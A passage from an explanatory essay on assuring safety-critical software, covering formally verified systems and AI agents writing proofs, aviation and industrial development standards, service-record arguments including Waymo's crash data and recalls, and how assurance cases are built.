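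This proof covers a hardware failure, a power cut, whose effects the model specifies. For example, the model assumes that the disk writes each sector either completely or not at all. Parnas had in mind unknown failures, such as a damaged sensor that keeps sending plausible data. Engineers can prove that a program survives every failure they list, but they have to compile the list by other means.

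### Testing verified software

Several groups have tested verified programs to see whether the proofs made a difference. The best known comparison used Csmith, a program from the University of Utah that writes random C programs. Its creators compiled these with 11 compilers and looked for differences in the results. This was a fair way to detect errors because they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. Over three years they reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

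Testing with Csmith found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code, all caused by bugs in a front end that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert produced code that the assembler rejected. The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. After six years of processor time, Csmith had found no further wrong code in the version under development, although it had found errors in the central, optimising stages of every other compiler tested.

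Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that after Csmith seemed to have run out of bugs to find in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more, because any generator misses some bugs. This weakens the claim that CompCert had no faults left, but it affects the comparison between compilers much less, since they were all tested with the same generator.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a proof that the copies stay consistent. The team found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching.

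| Where the fault was | CompCert (wrong or invalid code) | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code, or its interface with the verified part | 6 | 11 |
| Specification or machine model | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 |
| Logic covered by the proof | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is impressive because the rules by which servers agree with each other are notoriously hard to implement, and the team found many mistakes in how unverified systems implement them. But 9 of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's unverified storage code, for instance, deleted the old copy of its data before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash in between lost both. One failure came from a function that Verdi's programmers had verified. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover.

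Two of the bugs in the verification tools could have made them accept incorrect programs. The specification bug in IronFleet was subtler. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code detected duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require duplicate detection. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised. Someone building a payment system on IronFleet might have assumed that it was.

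These faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines where verified and unverified code met. Ordinary testing works well on so little code, and a toolkit the team wrote to find such faults detected 13 of the 16. The seL4 project still tests its kernel too, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

### What AI has done to the cost

AI agents are well suited to writing proofs, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and nobody has to trust or even read what the agents write. Results from 2026 suggest that agents have cut the cost of writing proofs by a large factor.

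| Project | What people proved | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 25 person-years |
| First CompCert | A C compiler | 42,000 lines, with the compiler | 3 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| CompCert4Lean (2026) | A translation of CompCert | From 149,038 lines of Rocq | about 6 weeks |
| Signal (2026) | Core of a messaging protocol | Millions of lines | 4 weeks |

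The 102 days Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent on the xv6 proof would total just over half a person-year if both had worked on nothing else. About 12 of the 25 person-years on seL4 went into verifying the kernel itself, so the xv6 proof, which is more detailed, took roughly one-twentieth of the human time. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the agents. It also slightly overstates the agents' contribution, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich are specialists who planned the proof in detail and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

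The agents working on CompCert4Lean needed less help. One expert had 1,071 interactions with them, only three of which gave technical direction. But CompCert had already been proved, so the agents had a complete example to follow.

The Signal project started from the code of a widely used product, an encrypted messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp also uses. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions. They say the proof is over three million lines long, while Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 6.5 million lines of Lean. DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

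When proofs take less work, verified software is also easier to change. A proof can fail after a small edit to the program or an update to the prover. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code he had proved seven years earlier that was still correct but no longer passed the latest prover. Repairing the proof would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to an agent. (He works for AdaCore, which sells such tools.) Wang and colleagues had an agent improve their compiler for 24 hours. Programs compiled with the improved version ran 11.7 per cent faster than those compiled with the original CompCert, and the correctness theorem still held.

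Logical Intelligence (2026) reported in May that its agent solved 94 per cent of VeriSoftBench, a set of proof tasks from real software. Results like this are making the effort of proof a weak excuse for leaving a small safety-critical program unproved.

### Whether the specification is right

The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". People still have to read the specification, and it can be long. According to Libnanews' *Signal* (2026), readers must take about 26,000 lines of the Signal work on trust, including the description of the processor. That is a small fraction of the proof but more than three times the length of seL4's verified code. The team also assumed, rather than proved, that the low-level cryptographic routines work as intended.

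Cryptographers have published standards to work from. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a sensible approach when proofs take little effort to produce, which is to keep specifications close to the wording of the standards and make theorems easier to review, even when the agents then have more to prove. No such standard exists for telling a warhead from a decoy, so Parnas's objection about the missing specification is as strong as it was in 1985.

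One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues found the gap in IronFleet this way. The DeepMind team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the agents proved both versions insecure. Such tests can reveal a missing requirement, but only if somebody thinks of breaking the feature it should have protected.

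The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but deliberately does not require it to print anything, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Running the system confirmed that it does respond. For flight controls, a proof that the software never sends a wrong command would be little use without a second proof that the right command arrives in time.

The model of the machine can be wrong too. While proving xv6 correct, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor. Their proof also assumes that each core's writes to memory reach the other cores in order, so it doesn't apply to chips that reorder writes, which the RISC-V standard permits. An assessor therefore can't reasonably assign a higher probability to a proved program being perfect than to its specification and machine model being right.

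Proof would have helped with some of the failures described earlier but not others. An attempt to prove that NATS's flight-plan program met its requirements would have failed because of the missing logic, exposing the fault. A proof that the A300's monitor met its requirements would have succeeded, but the displays would still have gone blank. The Patriot is an intermediate case. A proof could have established that its clock was accurate enough for a few hours, but only with that time limit as an explicit assumption. Somebody at Dhahran could then have known that the battery had been on for too long.

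## Development standards and the record of systems in service

Most safety-critical software in service has no proof of correctness, and nobody has tested it for long enough to show that it meets the failure rate its regulator requires. Regulators accept it largely because its developers followed a standard that prescribes how to develop such software. Defenders of this practice cite how well the resulting systems have performed.

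### DO-178C and its levels

The standard for airliner software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Its core differs little from that of DO-178B, the 1992 version. A manufacturer first works out the worst that could happen to the aircraft if the software malfunctioned. This determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet. An objective is something they must show with evidence, such as that the tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, someone who did not do the work must check it.

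| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise | Limit on that effect, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and branch, plus MC/DC | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and branch | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code | – |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing | – |

The limits in the last column come from the regulators' rules for aircraft systems, and DO-178C does not connect them to the objectives. It warns, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The limit for level A is a hundred times stricter than for level B, but level A adds only two objectives and more independent checking. Nobody has shown that these additions make failures a hundred times rarer, which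 may be why DO-178C includes the warning.

One of the additions is MC/DC, short for modified condition/decision coverage. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers on an aircraft's wings if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Carrying weight | Spinning | Raise spoilers? |
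|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so they show that this condition affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for weight, and tests 3 and 4 for spinning. At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because they produce both outcomes. But if the programmer had reversed the check for spinning wheels, both would still pass, while tests 3 and 4 would fail. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

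MC/DC measures how thoroughly tests exercise existing code. NATS's flight-plan program failed because required logic was missing, and missing code has no conditions to cover. Only a test derived from the requirement could have exposed the omission. DO-178C requires such tests, and testers measure coverage to find what the tests missed.

### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

Many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each with a band of permitted failure probabilities:

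| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, and the software that carries out the function inherits it. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out that, oddly, the SIL comes with a reliability requirement but developers do not have to show that their software meets it. Instead, they have to use the development methods that IEC 61508 recommends, or "highly recommends", for that level. Ladkin and Littlewood thought developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability of the software itself to an assessor, but knew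 of very few cases in which they had done so adequately.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that people who depended on the standard still did not agree on what developing a system with the practices for a given SIL allowed them to claim about it. They explained that the practices fit the failure-rate bands poorly because reviews, proofs and coding rules are meant to prevent or remove faults, which makes them evidence for a probability of perfection rather than for a failure rate. Suppose the SIL 4 practices produced a perfect program nine times in ten. An assessor could then be 90 per cent confident that a new program developed with them will never fail, but would have no grounds for saying that an imperfect one fails less than once in a hundred million hours.

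### Whether the practices work

A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that a better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to count as evidence that a particular system is dependable. A factory can judge its process by sampling its goods because it makes the same item thousands of times, whereas software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so the quality of one program is a poor guide to the quality of the next. The committee added that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

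The committee wanted developers to argue from direct evidence about the system, an approach known as goal-based regulation. It still saw a use for process, for instance in showing that the installed program is the one that analysts proved or tested.

Daniel Jackson, who chaired the committee, blamed the lack of knowledge partly on a lack of data. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* he contrasted software with cars, for which American officials record every fatal road accident and researchers can relate the risk to design features. No agency did the same for software, and accident reports that mentioned software seldom gave enough detail to learn from. He also pointed out that certified systems sometimes fail catastrophically. In Panama in 2001, patients received fatal overdoses from a radiotherapy system that American regulators had certified.

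Jackson singled out MC/DC as an extremely costly requirement whose benefits studies had yet to substantiate. In 2000, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson reported some evidence in its favour from an experiment on the attitude-control software of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. They first tested the software against its requirements and then added the tests needed for MC/DC. The extra tests found important errors that the first set had missed, but took about 40 per cent of the total testing time. The result is a good reason to use MC/DC, but finding errors in one program does not show how much the method reduces the failure rate of airliner software.

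The best published fault counts also suggest that some methods help. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reported that good practice at the time left less than one fault per thousand lines of delivered code. Praxis, a British company that developed software with mathematical methods, had recorded only 0.22 faults per thousand lines in a system that advises helicopters landing on ships, and 0.04 in a smart-card project. But the programs had 27,000 and 100,000 lines, so these rates still amount to about six and four faults respectively. Ladkin distinguished this kind of work from following a general model of good process, which nobody had reliably linked to better software. He thought neither could support claims of extremely low failure rates.

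### The airliner record

Daniels and Tudor think experience has answered these doubts. More than 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021, and in nearly 30 years investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner carrying passengers to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly.

We can roughly estimate how strong this evidence is. If each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, that fleet would fly some 90 million hours a year. The fleet was smaller in earlier years, and many older aircraft had software that predated the standard, so suppose the relevant total is a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, a billion hours without such a loss supports a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, of fewer than three losses per billion hours from all the software on an aircraft combined. This is much better than sceptics of the standard might have expected.

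The service record, however, is an average over hundreds of programs, and a new program has no hours in service. The record also does not separate the effect of the standard from the effects of experienced teams, cautious changes to older designs, backup systems, and pilots who cope when software malfunctions. All new airliners have had to satisfy similar rules, so there is no comparison group.

The count also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor describe several. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until the landing-gear struts on both sides registered weight. At São Paulo in 2007, the pilot of another A320 pulled back only one of the two thrust levers because the reverser on the other engine was out of order. The software required both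 levers to be at idle or in reverse before it deployed either reverser, which contributed to another overrun.

The worst case was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down automatically by adjusting the tail. MCAS implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements let it push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. This led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

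Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are now the weakest part of development and deserve most of the effort. The accidents support this conclusion. But it also limits what the record can show about safety, because a program that correctly implements a dangerous requirement still endangers passengers. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft applies to the catastrophic event, whatever kind of mistake causes it.

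Counting lost aircraft also leaves out near misses. On 30 October 2025, an A320 flown by JetBlue from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Several people were injured, and the aircraft diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. On 28 November it told airlines to modify about 6,000 A320-family aircraft immediately. Most only had to return to the previous software version in one flight-control computer, which took a few hours.

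The recall counts in favour of the oversight system, since Airbus acted within a month, before anyone died. But the A320's service record, which goes back to 1988, did not show how a later version would respond to corrupted data.

### A telephone network with a good record

In 1985, optimists about missile defence chose America's long-distance telephone network as their example. Few large systems had a better record. By January 1990, AT&T ran the network on 114 large switches with identical software, and it had installed a new version on all of them in mid-December 1989.

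On the afternoon of 15 January, a switch in New York detected a minor problem and took itself out of service for a few seconds to reset, as its designers intended. When it returned, it began sending calls to its neighbours. The new software had a fault in how it handled a switch's return. If two messages from the recovering switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second, the neighbour could corrupt its own data and reset too. Its return then caused the same problem in other switches. The resets spread around the network for nine hours, and about half of all calls failed. Engineers traced the fault to a misplaced "break", an instruction to leave a block of code.

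The years of good service before December came from earlier versions of the software. The new version had run for about a month on 114 switches, or about 80,000 switch-hours. That figure overstates the evidence, because the failure that mattered was of the whole network, which had run the new version for only about 700 hours.

The outage was unusual for telephone software. Richard Kuhn, of the US standards institute NIST, later analysed large telephone outages between 1992 and 1994 and attributed only about 2 per cent of customers' lost service time to software errors. Most software failures affected a small part of the network and were quick to correct. In a flight-control program, though, the occasional fault that stops everything at once matters most.

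### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers nevertheless often want to use a program's history in place of evidence about how it was built. Under IEC 61508 they can argue that existing software is "proven in use", and an annex lists the hours of failure-free operation needed for each SIL. For 99 per cent confidence, SIL 4 requires 4.6 billion hours, and SIL 3 a tenth of that. These figures use the strict end of each SIL's band. Ladkin and Littlewood's table uses the lenient end, so its figures are ten times lower.

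Several conditions must hold before these hours count:

- The software must be the same version, running on the same hardware.
- The new use must present the same inputs, in the same proportions.
- Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure.
- The chance of failure must not depend on what the program did earlier.
- No unrecorded feature of the old surroundings can have affected the results.

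Ladkin and Littlewood consider a customer who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about a hundred million hours without a failure of the relevant function. The operating system's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened since it started, so a single input, in the mathematical sense, is the whole sequence of events from start-up to shutdown, including their timing. Such a sequence will almost certainly never recur, so the logs cover a tiny selection of the possible sequences. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show that future use will match that selection.

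They insist that the old and new patterns of use must be identical, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the program then stops doing its normal job. That combination never occurred in the operating history, so the history shows no failures. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail each time, even though every other input is the same as before.

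A service record can support a modest reliability claim even if the new operating conditions are not identical to the old ones. If one input in 10,000 is of a new kind and the rest follow the old pattern, the probability of failure can rise by at most one in 10,000. That may be tolerable in a system that needs a probability of failure on demand of one in a thousand. But for a claim of one in a billion, one new input in a hundred million could make the claim wrong by a factor of ten.

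Software that has been dependable in one setting can fail in another. Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had been dependable on Ariane 4, but the software's assumptions about the flight no longer held, and the rocket was destroyed on its first launch in 1996. The relevant difference can also be something that nobody suspects. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

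The conditions are easiest to meet for software that returns to a fixed initial state after each demand. A reactor protection system may store a series of temperatures to work out how fast they are rising, but if it then resets, each demand is a separate trial. Its history can support a claim, provided that the later demands resemble the earlier ones and the log is complete. The large operating systems and libraries that manufacturers would most like to reuse are the hardest to treat this way.

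### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Self-driving cars are now producing one of the largest public service records of any safety-critical software. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, how long such a record would have to be. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

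3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

This assumes perfect results. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

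The requirement for cars is mild by the standards of aviation. At 25 miles an hour, the rate for human drivers is about one death in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft. Cars can approach the mileage needed to show that they meet the requirement only because it is this mild.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the total was 50 million miles higher than in the company's previous report, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

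But those miles included a death. The Arizona news report *Data* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was killed by another car. Nothing in the account suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so a like-for-like count has to include this one. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

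### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. These are Waymo's results for all its driverless miles through June 2026, with the number of crashes that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
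| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on similar roads, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

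The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo needs a police report to classify such a crash, and lists it as "unknown" until the report arrives. There are only about three confirmed cases, so a few more would noticeably change the percentage, but they would hardly change the conclusion that the cars have far fewer of these crashes. The comparison covers city streets and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

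An outside study reached a similar but more modest result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Per mile, they had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans, but the sample was small.

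The IIHS could make this calculation only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. The IIHS president, David Harkey, thought the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

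The evidence as a whole strongly indicates that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. It describes the fleet's average record across successive versions of the software.

### What a software update does to the count

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo changes both, but it pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data for each. Researchers commonly pool data this way when they estimate the overall effect of a safety technology. An assessor who followed Littlewood's cautious rule for corrected programs would count only the miles driven on the latest release.

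Suppose one release ran unchanged for the latest 50 million miles without a death. At 95 per cent confidence, this would support a claim of fewer than six deaths per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than five times the rate for human drivers in 2013. Earlier releases are surely relevant to a later one that shares most of their code, so ignoring their mileage is too pessimistic. But nobody has a well-tested rule for how much of it to count, and Waymo's recent history shows why counting all of it would be unsafe.

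In autumn 2025, Waymo cars were passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo sent a correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records. The old software had sometimes prioritized not obstructing traffic over waiting for the bus. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the correction had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as saying that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date.

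Freeway roadworks caused similar trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because, according to NHTSA, cars using them might enter a closed construction zone and keep going. Waymo had stopped driving on freeways in May and resumed in the summer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of its cars then drove into closed zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions. California banned the cars from its freeways in November, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy.

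Some corrections change the operating conditions as well as the program. After one of its cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo used weather controls and new maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to NHTSA. The miles driven before and after this precaution therefore come from different operational profiles.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures, so they do not add to its injury-crash count. A car that illegally passes a school bus when no child is crossing does not add to it either. Both count as failures in a proven-in-use argument, but an assessor who looked only at crashes would have missed them. They became known because drivers, schools and police reported what they had seen.

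Before a new release drives on public roads, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough by assembling the results of simulations and other tests into a safety case. It does not use its crash record to make this decision, but later checks the decision against the crashes that occur.

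## How an assurance case is built

A safety case like Waymo's has to combine several kinds of evidence because no single kind is strong enough. The developer has to explain how the evidence fits together, and someone outside the project has to be able to check the explanation.

### Why regulators began asking for arguments

A regulator can specify the precautions a company must take and send inspectors to check them. This works well for equipment whose dangers the regulator already understands. Early nuclear reactors were new and differed from one another, so the British authorities made operators responsible for showing that their reactors were safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

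Under this system, the operator must show that the risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group on reactor software, calls the system essentially non-prescriptive. The operator proposes how to make the plant safe, and the inspectors decide whether the operator's justification is good enough.

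The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that many safety regulations imposed solutions instead of setting objectives. He recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

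The Ministry of Defence did something similar for software. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, its contractors must justify the system they deliver with a "software reliability case", and even their bids must include one for the proposed design.

### The steps

Suppose a chemical reactor can explode if its contents get too hot. A small program reads the temperature and, when it passes a limit, closes the valve that feeds the reactor. The program's developer has to build an assurance case for it.

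An assurance case starts with a claim. The National Research Council's committee wanted a claim to state the property the system should have, the assumptions about its surroundings, and how dependable it must be, preferably as a number. Jackson, the committee's chairman, adds in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that the property should describe the physical world. For a radiotherapy machine, the claim should state a limit on the dose the patient receives. A claim about the signal sent to the beam would leave out everything that can go wrong between the signal and the dose. For the chemical reactor, the claim could be that when the contents pass their safe temperature, version 2.1 of the program orders the valve to close within a second, and fails to do so on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A separate case would cover the sensors and the valve.

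The developer then lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and works out how the program could contribute to each. The main hazard here is overheating, and the program could contribute by failing to send the order, sending it late or cancelling it too soon. Needless shutdowns also carry some risk, so they get a separate claim with its own number. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers should try to eliminate a hazard before trying to make it less likely. Here, that would mean using a reaction that cannot overheat, which would need no shutdown program.

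The main claim is usually too broad for any one piece of evidence to support, so the developer divides it into smaller claims, such as one for each hazard, component or operating mode. The developer can also support a single claim with separate lines of reasoning, called legs, each of which could be sufficient alone. The process continues until evidence can directly support each of the smallest claims.

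Littlewood and colleagues found that evidence in several industries came from the system's design, the development process, experience in use, and analysis such as proofs. They usually preferred direct evidence to indirect, and numbers to qualitative judgments. They thought that a proof that a kind of failure cannot happen may carry more weight than statistics showing that it is rare, but noted that all such rules have exceptions.

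Each division of a claim into smaller claims also needs a justification, because it is easy to leave a gap. If the developer makes a claim for each operating mode but forgets start-up, the main claim may be false even though every smaller claim is true. Jackson wants a case to be complete enough that the reviewer never has to fill a gap by intuition. The developer should state each assumption the case rests on and who is responsible for ensuring that it holds.

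Next, the developer looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Each defeater should be specific enough to investigate, such as "The tests include no demands during start-up" rather than "The tests may be unrealistic". The developer then answers the defeater, changes the system, weakens the claim, or records the doubt as unresolved.

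Independent reviewers then examine the case. The National Research Council's committee suggested as a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. If checking a case takes as long as writing it, the case is probably too convoluted to rely on.

Finally, the developer has to keep the case current, because a change to the program, the plant or the way people use it can invalidate old evidence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, changes to the protection software at the Darlington nuclear station in Canada became impossible to approve after the software entered service, because nobody could feasibly show that a change would do no harm. Such problems are easier to avoid if the developer starts the case along with the design, while there is still time to choose a simpler program that would be easier to justify.

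### Two notations and a complete small case

Developers often draw large cases as diagrams, using one of two notations. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* describes the approach of Adelard, a London consultancy, which became known as Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Researchers at the University of York developed the other, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

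| Part of the case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Something that has to be true | Claim | Goal |
| How smaller claims support a larger one | Argument | Strategy |
| Test results, proofs and records | Evidence | Solution |
| Why a step is valid | Side-claim | Justification |
| The setting | Part of the claim, or a note | Context |

The notations differ mainly in their symbols and in how much they separate out. A diagram in either can still contain a bad argument. In CAE terms, the case for the shutdown program looks like this:

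- **Claim 1.** In this plant, version 2.1 fails to order a shutdown in time on fewer than one demand in 1,000.
- **Argument.** Claim 2 and Claim 3 each support Claim 1 without the other.
  - **Claim 2, the testing leg.** The program has a pfd below one in 1,000, with 99 per cent confidence.
    - *Evidence:* a log of 4,602 simulated demands without a failure, and the plant records from which the testers chose them.
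    - *Side-claim:* the demands follow the operational profile, and the oracle detects every failure.
  - **Claim 3, the proof leg.** The program never fails.
    - *Evidence:* a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification for every input.
    - *Side-claim:* the specification orders a shutdown whenever the reactor needs one, and the installed program is the one that the analysts proved.

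The developer has found three defeaters:

| Reason for doubt | Leg affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The plant now uses a faster reaction than in the records | Testing | Choose new demands and repeat the tests |
| The compiler may have altered the program | Proof | Compare the installed code with the proved code |
| The specification may give the wrong temperature limit for start-up | Both | Ask chemists to work out the right result of each test without using the specification |

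The last row shows how a doubtful oracle can weaken both legs. Suppose the contents become unstable above 150°C during start-up and above 200°C at other times, but the specification mentions only 200°C. The programmers follow it, so the proof succeeds. If the testers built their oracle from the same document, every test passes too. But the program acts too late on every demand during start-up. If those make up a tenth of real demands, its pfd is one in ten, a hundred times worse than claimed. So anyone with reason to doubt the oracle should also doubt the specification, and therefore the proof that relies on it.

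### What a second leg adds

The case for using two legs of argument resembles the case for redundant programs. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare it to the sayings "two heads are better than one" and "don't put all your eggs in one basket". If each leg leaves a 10 per cent doubt, multiplying the doubts to claim 99 per cent confidence is valid only if they are independent.

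Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, tested this idea on a mathematical model of a case very like the one above. Their model assumes that a wrong oracle never notices a failure, and that any program can pass a proof against a wrong specification. In one example, the assessor thinks that the specification is 80 per cent likely to be right, and the same for the oracle, with a 10 per cent chance that both are wrong. These are the resulting doubts about whether the pfd is below one in 1,000:

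| Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Proof | 12% |
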